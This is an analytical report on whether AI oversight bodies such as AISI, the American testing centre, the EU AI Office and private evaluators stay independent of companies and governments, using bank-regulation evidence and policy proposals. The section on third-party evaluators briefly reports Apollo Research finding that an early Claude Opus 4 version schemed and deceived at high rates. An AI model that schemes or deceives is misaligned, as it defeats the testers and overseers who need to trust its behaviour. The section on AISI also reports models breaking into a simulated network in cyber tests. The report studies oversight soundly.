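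The OTS had a financial motive to go easy on Washington Mutual, but the motive alone doesn't prove that it did. Plenty of people who received no fees from the thrift also misjudged the housing market. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the thrift tried to use its importance to the agency's budget to get lenient treatment, and that it succeeded.

Congress decided in July 2010 to abolish the OTS, and the agency merged into the OCC in October 2011, 22 years after its creation. *The death of a regulator* found that supervision of the former OTS banks became stricter after the change, and that their lending to small businesses rose by about 10%, contrary to the usual fear that strict supervision reduces lending. But the OCC also lived on fees from the banks it supervised, so the source of funding can't fully explain why the OTS was more lenient. The merger also left banks with one fewer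 regulator to choose from.

Thrifts could threaten to leave the OTS from the beginning, so the 18 years between the agency's creation and Countrywide's move don't measure how quickly it lost its independence. The threat became more serious as individual thrifts grew. An agency funded equally by 1,000 companies loses 0.1% of its income when one leaves, while an agency funded equally by five loses 20%. If AI companies could choose among official overseers and take their fees with them, each overseer would probably be closer to the five-company case from its first year.

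### State and federal examiners at the same bank

One failed agency can't show whether fees generally make regulators lenient. Agarwal and colleagues' study of alternating bank examiners is more useful because the agencies taking turns were funded differently. State regulators charged each bank a fee based on its assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charged nothing for examinations.

The study covers 1996 to 2010. Examiners took turns rating each bank from 1 (the best) to 5, every 12 or 18 months depending mainly on the bank's size. The schedule did not depend on the bank's condition, so federal examiners were not simply arriving after things had gone wrong.

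Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to the three worst ratings. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. On average, switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's own ratings. Banks were 40% more likely to end up in severe financial distress if the past gap between their federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger.

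Some of the evidence suggests that fees made state examiners more lenient. They were especially lenient toward large banks, which paid the most in fees. The gap in ratings was about 30% wider for a bank one standard deviation larger than average. States with more lenient regulators also attracted more new banks, as one would expect if banks were seeking out lenient regulators.

But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to change regulator. Agarwal and colleagues had no figures for the fees each state collected, so they could not separate these explanations. They also point out that the fees sometimes went into a state's general funds instead of to the regulator.

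The local economy had a larger effect than bank size. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings widened by about half. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that state regulators were protecting local jobs and credit, and that some also lacked money and skilled staff. States that spent more of their budget on training had smaller gaps. The researchers found no support for corruption or the revolving door as an explanation. In an earlier version of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) said that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states, so this conclusion seems to depend on the method of analysis.

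Sparing a weak bank to protect jobs may be a mistake, but it is not capture unless the banks brought it about.

The Federal Reserve was strict too, although it does not insure deposits. It made 73% of the downgrades at the banks it shared with state examiners, compared with 60% for the FDIC at its own shared banks. Having to pay depositors when a bank fails might therefore explain why the FDIC was strict, but it can't explain the Federal Reserve's behaviour.

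A broader comparison in the same study supports the fee explanation more than Agarwal and colleagues suggest. It covered all types of bank, including those under the OCC and the OTS. After adjusting for differences between banks and between quarters, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were still tougher than the state regulators, but the OCC and the OTS were not significantly different from the states. The OCC, the OTS and the states all charged fees to banks that could switch regulators. Agarwal and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because banks chose whether to be under the OCC or the OTS, which could have distorted the result. Still, we would expect this pattern if competing for fees made regulators lenient.

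### Public budgets and politicians

Public funding prevents firms from punishing an overseer by withholding fees, but makes it easier for politicians to punish it, since they can cut its budget without interfering with any particular finding. A testing institute that loses a third of its staff will test fewer models, or test them for less time, even if its reports are completely honest. Firms can also lobby the politicians who set the budget, so a cut can be a form of industry capture as well as political control.

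Bank regulation provides some evidence of how politicians use power over an overseer. *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability* studied a Progressive Era reform in the early twentieth century that put previously independent state bank regulators under governors. Afterwards, fewer state-regulated banks failed during campaigns for governor. The study found no such fall among nationally chartered banks, or during campaigns for other offices. The obvious explanation is that officials delayed closing weak banks until after the election. The delays also reduced business bankruptcies during the campaigns, which helps explain why a governor would want them.

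The governors had authority over the regulators as well as control of their budgets, so this doesn't isolate the effect of public funding. More recent evidence suggests that politicians can influence an overseer even when it has its own income. *Does Political Influence Distort Banking Regulation?*, by Papadimitri, Pasiouras and colleagues, studied US commercial banks from 2000 to 2015. A bank was less likely to face formal regulatory action if its headquarters were in the home state of a politician who chaired a congressional committee on banking or finance. The banks' regulators, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, do not rely on Congress for their yearly budgets. The politicians may have been protecting local jobs, which would be political control, or responding to requests from the banks, which would be closer to capture.

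### Can a levy do better?

Under a compulsory levy, the industry funds its overseer and no single firm can withdraw its money. Supervision of large European banks is a partial test of this arrangement. The European Central Bank took over that supervision in 2014 and charges the banks a compulsory fee, which they cannot avoid by choosing another supervisor. According to *Supranational supervision*, local supervisors had favoured larger banks, and central supervision removed this bias but also made banks' models of their own risks less informative. Some national supervisors had also been funded by compulsory levies, so the improvement probably came more from the central supervisor's distance from local interests than from its funding. The European experience still shows that a supervisor can take money from an industry without favouring the firms that pay the most.

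Congress sets the budget of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, and the NRC recovers most of it from the companies it licenses, through annual fees and hourly charges for work such as reviewing applications. A reactor owner can't take its fees to a more lenient regulator, so the NRC doesn't face the pressure that the OTS did. But collecting fees did not protect it from the 2025 executive order that called for staff cuts, or stop the president from dismissing a commissioner.

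The NRC's hourly charges create another incentive, because a slow review brings in more money than a quick one. Applicants can reasonably complain that the agency has little financial reason to hurry. In response, the executive order capped the fees the NRC can recover when it misses a deadline, but a cap could make the agency hurry too much. If the NRC charged $300 an hour and a safety question needed another 500 hours after a review had reached its cap, the agency would have to find $150,000 elsewhere or drop the question.

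An AI levy that charged for each model tested would give the overseer more money when companies released more models. A levy based on revenue would tie the overseer's budget to the industry's growth. It would be safer to fix the total for several years and divide it among the companies. If one of five equal contributors then left the market, the other four would each pay 25% instead of 20%, and the overseer's budget would stay the same.

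A levy's main attraction is that it could pay for expertise. The tester in the previous section earns $150,000 at a public institute and could earn $600,000 at an AI company. Closing that gap for 100 testers would cost $45 million a year, or $9 million for each of five companies. A legislature might refuse to spend taxpayers' money on salaries several times those of ministers, but it might let the industry pay. Higher salaries would also reduce the temptation to leave, which a one-year cooling-off period barely affects.

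A levy does not settle who controls the money, however. If ministers can change the total every year, they can threaten the overseer as easily as they could with a public budget. Companies that sit on the board approving the overseer's spending regain some of the influence that a compulsory levy was supposed to remove. The levy has to be compulsory because a company could stop making voluntary contributions after a report it disliked. AISI and its American counterpart would need new legislation to impose one.

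## What has happened to the independence of AI oversight bodies since 2023?

Governments, above all the American one, have been responsible for most of the documented interference with AI oversight bodies since 2023. They can interfere because politicians control the budgets of AISI and CAISI, and can also replace their leaders or decide what their staff may publish. Companies influence these bodies mainly by controlling who gets to test a model.

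The table lists the main events. The labels are judgments, and several are arguable.

| Date | Body | Event | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Epoch AI, a research group | Discloses that OpenAI paid for one of its benchmarks | Dependence on industry |
| February 2025 | AISI | Ministers change its focus from safety to security | Political control, mild |
| April 2025 | EU AI Office | US government objects to a draft code for AI companies | Attempted political control |
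| May 2025 | Apollo Research | Advises Anthropic against releasing an early model | Evidence of independence |
| June 2025 | CAISSI | Commerce Department drops "safety" from its name | Political control |
| August 2025 | METR | Needs OpenAI's approval to publish a report on GPT-5 | Dependence on industry |
| April 2026 | CAISSI | White House removes a new director after four days | Political control |
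| June 2026 | CAISSI | Administration restricts what it can publish | Political control |
| June 2026 | CAISSI | Rejects Anthropic's first safety fixes | Evidence of independence from industry |
| July 2026 | CAISSI | Next director resigns after three months | Unclear |
| September 2026 | AISI | White House asks companies to withhold models from it | Political control, made possible by dependence on industry |
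| October 2026 | CAISSI | White House plans to take over its senior staff | Political control |
| November 2026 | AISI | Warns the prime minister about the limits of safety methods | Weak evidence of independence |
| December 2026 | AISI | Publishes alarming test results for two OpenAI models | Evidence of independence |

### The American testing centre

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation at the time: "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the institute's tests were voluntary, and it had no power to limit anyone. Lutnick also wanted CAISI to both evaluate and "enhance" American innovation, which combines safety work with promotion. Congress separated those two roles for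 nuclear power in 1974.

The new mission seems to have had little effect on the testing. According to two sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre kept testing frontier models as it had under President Biden. The second name change, to CAISSI in autumn 2026, replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers.

The administration has intervened more directly in who runs the centre. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it, and he lasted four days. According to Mitchell, the department said it decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still joining. The Washington Post reported instead that the White House pushed him out because senior advisers, who had not known about the appointment, worried about his ties to an AI company (relayed in International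 Business Times' *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit*, 2026).

This worry is reasonable at face value, and removing Burns could even be seen as guarding against capture. But Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, had also worked at OpenAI, and he was still at the centre after Burns was removed. Burns's link to Anthropic may explain the difference, since the company was in open dispute with the administration after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Christiano's case isn't conclusive, though, because the director's post is more sensitive than his. Either way, the White House exercised political control by choosing the overseer's staff.

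Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not named one by early November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The acting director was Arvind Raman, who also runs the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

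### What the centre may publish

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The order let the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the testing centre. In his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd cited reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked the White House to let it continue.

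The centre still published some work after the order. NIST lists reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and new draft guidance on testing. In July, the centre and AISI jointly assessed a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. He also complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

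The restriction therefore seems to have mainly affected findings about American models. But NIST's list appears to include no assessments of American frontier models after June 2025, so the centre may have stopped issuing such reports before the order.

Domestic AI companies might want an overseer to publish the weaknesses of foreign models and withhold those of domestic ones, but there is no sign that they asked for this. ABC News reports that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The administration's stated concern was national security, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help an attacker. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it.

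### Who gives the orders

In April 2026, the month Burns joined and left, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. In October Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, but their account fits the earlier report.

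Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both views are predictions, and neither side pointed to a finding that had changed. Kratsios did work in the industry before he joined the administration, at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

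The arrangement has already proved unstable. In November the White House fired Cairncross after a series of outages, according to sources cited in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The testing centre's staff thus lost another of their managers, although nothing links his dismissal to the centre.

The best evidence that the centre could still stand up to a company comes from June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take its newest models, Mythos and Fable, offline. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the centre and the NSA told Anthropic that the fixes weren't good enough, and it had to make more before the models returned on 1 July.

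This finding hurt Anthropic, but it did not necessarily take courage, because testers have little to fear from contradicting a company that their own government is already fighting. Transformer attributes the original block to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, with little influence from the centre's test results. When Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, learned of a way around the models' safeguards, he told the Treasury Secretary.

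The centre's small budget also makes it more reliant on what companies tell it. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets. Transformer also counts half of a two-year loan, which brings the centre's 2026 funding to $15 million, about a sixth of AISI's. AISI has more than three times as many staff. The difference shows in the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, these list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre.

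### AISI and its government

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services.

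The new focus did not obviously favour the companies, although the timing looks awkward. A finding that a model helps people build weapons is more likely to delay a release than a finding about bias. Governments are also entitled to set priorities for their own research bodies, so the change is political control only in a mild sense.

AISI has little formal separation from the rest of government. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. Until September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes the AI minister thanking her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. The same person was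 helping to test AI companies' models and to attract their investment, a small version of the double mandate that caused problems in nuclear regulation.

It may also have made the institute more influential. Transformer says AISI has more influence in government than its American counterpart, partly because of such links.

### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to AISI. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story the next day. The request came from Cairncross's office, so an official who helped manage the American testing centre was also delaying the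 work of the British one.

A senior administration official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies". In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the journalist Ross Kelly (2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the interruption was longer in its case.

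The interruption was a case of political control by a foreign government. Because AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, a request from the White House was enough to cause it. Anthropic also had good reason to agree, because the same administration had forced two of its models offline three months earlier. There is no evidence that either company wanted to avoid AISI's tests, and both had let the institute test earlier models. But a company that did want to avoid them could have done the same thing, and AISI could not have stopped it.

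Losing access for a few weeks matters more in AI than in most industries. An airline inspector who has to stay away for 17 days can come back to the same aircraft, but a tester who misses the period before a release can no longer get a problem fixed before the public starts using the model.

### Has AISI said things the companies didn't want to hear?

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned the government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read this passage to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcribed in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they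 will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

A captured institute would probably not have volunteered this. But the letter names no company, and Anthropic's chief executive had himself called in September for governments to "pace the frontier". The letter also suited the prime minister, who wants an international agreement on AI in 2027 and announced that he would publish the letter the same afternoon. It is therefore only weak evidence that the institute is independent of industry, and no evidence that it is independent of ministers.

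On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and put nobody in charge of defending the network, and it admitted that a setup mistake had given the models extra access at the start. A company about to sell these models would probably have preferred less publicity for the result. But OpenAI had already given both models its own "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and AISI said its findings supported that rating.

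The vulnerabilities that AISI finds before a release are also mixed evidence of its independence. Most companies are glad to learn about a flaw they can fix in a week, so AISI risks nothing by reporting it. The joint report on Kimi K3 was harsh, but neither institute relies on the model's Chinese developer for early access. In none of these cases did AISI publish a finding that an American company disputed and then get early access to that company's next model, which would be a much better sign of independence.

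### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office's first major task was a code of practice to explain how makers of general-purpose models could comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups took part.

Companies and governments both put pressure on the process. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that large AI developers got dedicated workshops with the experts, while other participants had far fewer chances to speak. That month the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to object to the draft.

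The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI became weaker in places. The third draft moved several risks to fundamental rights from the list companies had to assess to a list they could choose to consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. But the final version, published in July 2025, was strict enough that Meta refused to sign it. The companies got some of what they wanted, as they often do in a consultation, and it is hard to tell how much was due to lobbying and how much to their arguments.

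This episode was about writing rules, so it is little evidence of how the Office will treat a company that breaks them. The Office's enforcement powers are also too new for any drift in its decisions to show.

### Third-party evaluators

Private evaluators depend on the companies at least as much as AISI does, and some have accepted limits on what they can say. Epoch AI published a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. It did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the test until December, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Epoch AI later said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train its models on them. The score may still have been honest.

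METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for access. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication, which METR said was not true of any other report on its website. METR accepted this condition because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. Accepting it once could benefit the public if it allows a better evaluation, but if approval became a normal condition of access, companies would have a veto over the most informative reports.

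Apollo Research provides the clearest case of an evaluator giving unwelcome advice. In May 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in its safety document and released a later version. The episode reflects well on both organizations, but outsiders know about it only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

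### Who has changed sides?

Many of the people who built these bodies came from the companies they now test. The table is a partial list of well-known moves.

| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | The team that became METR | By 2022 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | AISI | 2023 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | AISI | By early 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | A research non-profit, earlier OpenAI | CAISSI | April 2024 |
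| Elizabeth Kelly | CAISSI | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | CAISSI | April 2026 |

Elizabeth Kelly's move comes closest to the traditional worry about the revolving door. She was the first director of the US institute, which signed a testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. There is no evidence that she favoured the company while in office, and a change of president gave her an obvious reason to leave. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, also became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

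Moves in the other direction are more common in this list. If AI testers resemble the SEC accountants whom Kubic and colleagues studied, their sympathy for former employers should be strongest in the first three to five years. All of AISI's early recruits were still in that period at the end of 2026. Not every leader has this background. The interim director whom AISI appointed in September 2025 came from GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency. When Leung stepped down as chief technology officer for personal reasons in September 2026, she became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

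News reports of individual job changes can't provide a turnover rate, because journalists follow directors and rarely notice the researchers who run the tests, and because a rate also requires knowing how many people stayed. Figures on how many testers leave each year and where they go would be more useful than more stories about directors.

### Does any event meet the test for capture?

No event in this record meets Carpenter and Moss's full test, which requires proof that the industry deliberately caused a shift in its favour.

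The restriction on CAISSI's reports comes close. The public has an interest in knowing what American models can do, and American companies may benefit from the restriction. But the White House ordered it, and no evidence shows that a company asked for it. Documents or testimony showing that companies lobbied for it could change this assessment. Transformer describes business leaders whom the president listens to, so companies do have a way to ask.

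OpenAI's right to approve METR's report doesn't show a loss of independence, for a different reason. OpenAI clearly wanted this control and got it, but there is no evidence that it removed or softened a finding. Even if it had, a change to a single report would not be a lasting shift.

The EU code is the closest match. Companies lobbied openly, and some drafts moved toward their positions. It is unclear whether the lobbying explains much of the change, because governments were also pressing for lighter rules and some of the companies' objections may have been right.

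These verdicts cover only events that became public. METR chose to disclose OpenAI's approval. If another evaluator had accepted the same condition without disclosing it, the table would not include that event.

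## Which protections do AI oversight bodies have on paper?

The White House removed the American testing centre's new director after four days, and companies withheld their latest models from AISI. No law prevented either, but rules that give an overseer formal independence could have. The table compares the rules for three government bodies with those for the private auditors that AI companies promised to hire under a White House accord in September 2026.

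| Protection | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office | Auditors under the accord | Evidence from other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company can't withhold the money | Yes, public budget | Yes, public budget | Yes, EU budget | No, the company pays | Good |
| Company can't choose its overseer | Yes, but it can refuse access | Yes, but it can refuse access | Yes | No | Good |
| Rotation or a second reviewer | Occasional joint tests with CAISSI | Occasional joint tests with AISI | Outside experts can raise alerts | Board committee receives the reports | Fairly good |
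| Cooling-off at entry | Conflicts handled case by case | About a year for a former employer | Conflict check before hiring | Not defined | Some, but a year looks too short |
| Cooling-off at exit | Permission needed for some jobs | Limits on contact, not on the job itself | Permission needed for some jobs | Not defined | Mixed |
| Protection from dismissal | Nothing special for its leaders | Very little for its director | Leaders answer to the Commission | Company can hire another auditor | Some, on political control |
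| Legal right of access | No | No | Yes | No | Individual cases |
| Duty to publish | No | No | No general duty | No | Little direct evidence |

The evidence is strongest for the first two protections because both were part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat report far more honestly. All three government bodies have both protections, but only the AI Office can insist on testing a model.

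The EU's AI Act also provides for a scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies and can alert the Office to a dangerous model. The panel is the closest thing any of these bodies has to a permanent second reviewer, but it can only advise the Office, which decides what to do.

The case for the last three protections depends more on particular episodes than on measured effects. But the American and British bodies lack all three, which made most of the interference they suffered in 2026 possible.

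### What staff may own and where they may work

In June 2023, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce that preceded AISI. He owned shares in four companies within its scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. The government's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), records that he sold his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth. The sale price was based on the date he became chair, so he did not profit from any later rise in value.

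Hogarth also agreed not to pass on non-public information and to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. He remained a partner at the venture capital firm Plural but promised to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope.

The strict rule on the sale price dealt with the most obvious conflict, since a chair who kept the shares could have gained from a reassuring test report. But a venture investor may still benefit whenever the AI industry does well, even if he stays out of particular deals. The three principal requirements in the register also don't cover jobs the chair might take after leaving AISI.

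AISI's staff are civil servants, so the UK's Business Appointment Rules apply to jobs they take after leaving. The rules generally apply for one year, or two years for the most senior officials. More junior staff need permission only in some cases, such as when they have dealt officially with the new employer. The department can impose a waiting period or forbid lobbying.

This system is flexible, which could help a small institute. For example, the department might delay the departure of a tester who knows unpublished tests but let a colleague leave at once. But the department also promotes the AI industry, and it may not want to offend a company or deter recruits.

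The American rules are more detailed. A new employee at CAISI should generally stay out of specific cases involving a company that employed her in the past year, unless the agency authorises her to take part. A criminal law also bars her from work that affects a company she owns shares in or is negotiating a job with. After leaving, she may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case she personally worked on. Senior officials face a one-year ban on contacting their old agency.

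These limits don't closely match the biases researchers have measured. A one-year entry rule would expire well before the bias of the SEC's accountants faded, and a rule that begins with job negotiations would not cover much of the favouritism shown by patent examiners.

Elizabeth Kelly could legally join Anthropic after leaving the American centre because the rules restrict what former officials do for a new employer, not who employs them. This approach may be reasonable, since the evidence that employment bans change decisions is mixed and AI experts are hard to recruit.

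The EU's Staff Regulations resemble the British system. For two years after leaving, former officials must tell their institution about a new job. The institution can refuse permission or set conditions if the job relates to their last three years of service and could conflict with its interests. The effect of this rule depends on how often the Commission refuses permission, and a Commission that needs scarce technical staff has reasons to be lenient. Before hiring someone, the institution must also check for personal interests that could compromise their independence.

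### The White House accord

Six companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It has one page of text and one page for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

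In December the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies can therefore hire auditors a month before they must set the standards for the controls those auditors will check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

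The accord does not define independence. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, complained that it also does not specify who is qualified to do the audits or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an auditor who helped design the controls she is now checking. Another auditor might agree to a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it, and leave customers thinking the whole system had passed.

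Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, made a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argued that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones, as happened with Gujarat's audits.

Desai and Sullivan each lead or work for a firm that sells audits, and rules on qualifications could bring those firms business or keep out cheaper rivals. That is a reason to be careful about the particular rules they want, but it doesn't weaken their basic complaint, because anyone can check whether a one-page text contains a definition.

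Groups that don't sell audits also want stronger rules. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued in a letter to senators, also signed by Common Cause and Public Citizen, that audits must be both mandatory and independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

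On paper, an auditor hired under the accord has less protection than Gujarat's factory auditors had even before the reform, because the accord creates no licence that she could lose.

Concern for reputation may also help keep oversight bodies independent. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the risk of such a severe penalty had not stopped Andersen from approving them.

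The board committee is the accord's most useful protection. An auditor who reports to independent directors is less exposed to pressure from the managers whose work she criticises. The companies could strengthen this by letting the committee choose and dismiss the auditor, as American law has required for the financial audits of listed companies since 2002. The directors would still answer to the company's shareholders, so the committee is no substitute for an overseer the company can't replace.

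Some audit standards already exist. Desai reports that the American accountants' professional body has joined with the company AIUC to combine an established review of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent tests are useful when models change quickly, but the company being tested could still choose a lenient tester each time. Desai concedes that better methods can't guarantee credible results.

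### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the accord, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

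That is better than anything in the accord, but Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, called the plan naive in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. He objected that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff come to see them as friends, and that a company that can redact reports already has too much control. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

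The experience of examiners stationed at the largest banks supervised by the New York Fed supports this worry. But Chiodo also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files can be as useless as none, so some closeness is hard to avoid. An evaluator could spend a few weeks inside the company and then write the report elsewhere, with a colleague who had never worked inside the company. This would fit the studies of returning inspectors better than a permanent desk or no access would.

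The limit on redactions also needs an enforcer. If Anthropic decided that an alarming passage was proprietary and the evaluator disagreed, someone other than Anthropic would need to settle the dispute. Otherwise, Anthropic would have much the same control over the evaluator's report that OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors. The bill's original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for two kinds of private overseer.

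Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check that it followed its own published safety framework. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Separately, government-licensed verifiers would judge whether frameworks and safeguards were good enough at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. The verifier's job matters more, because a company could pass its audit by following a bad framework.

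The rules for verifiers are the most detailed in these proposals. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would also have to report its sources of funding and review its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. It would lose the licence if its independence was compromised.

A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame. This rule gives verifiers a strong reason to document weaknesses. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make their reports less useful.

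The penalty matters only if someone discovers the false report. Without repeat checks like those in Gujarat, the Commerce Department might not learn that a verifier had been too lenient until an accident happened.

The protection for annual auditors is weaker. The company would choose its auditor and could pay for the work, provided that neither had a financial interest in the other, such as shares. The bill does not count the audit fee as a financial interest, even though an auditor who wants next year's fee has a reason to be lenient.

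Fathom, a group that supports the bill, calls the planned system a "competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". The Foundation for American Innovation also praises the verifiers' competitive incentives. Competition could reward technical skill, but if developers can choose their verifier, it could also reward leniency, as it may have when American banks could choose their regulator. Having the Commerce Department assign verifiers to developers would be safer, and verifiers would still have to compete to get and keep a licence.

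The bill leaves much of the definition of independence to regulations. A new under secretary of commerce, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would have 180 days to write them. A verifier could therefore be well protected from the companies but still depend for its licence on a department whose testing centre has lost two directors in a year.

Trahan has since introduced a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. It still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

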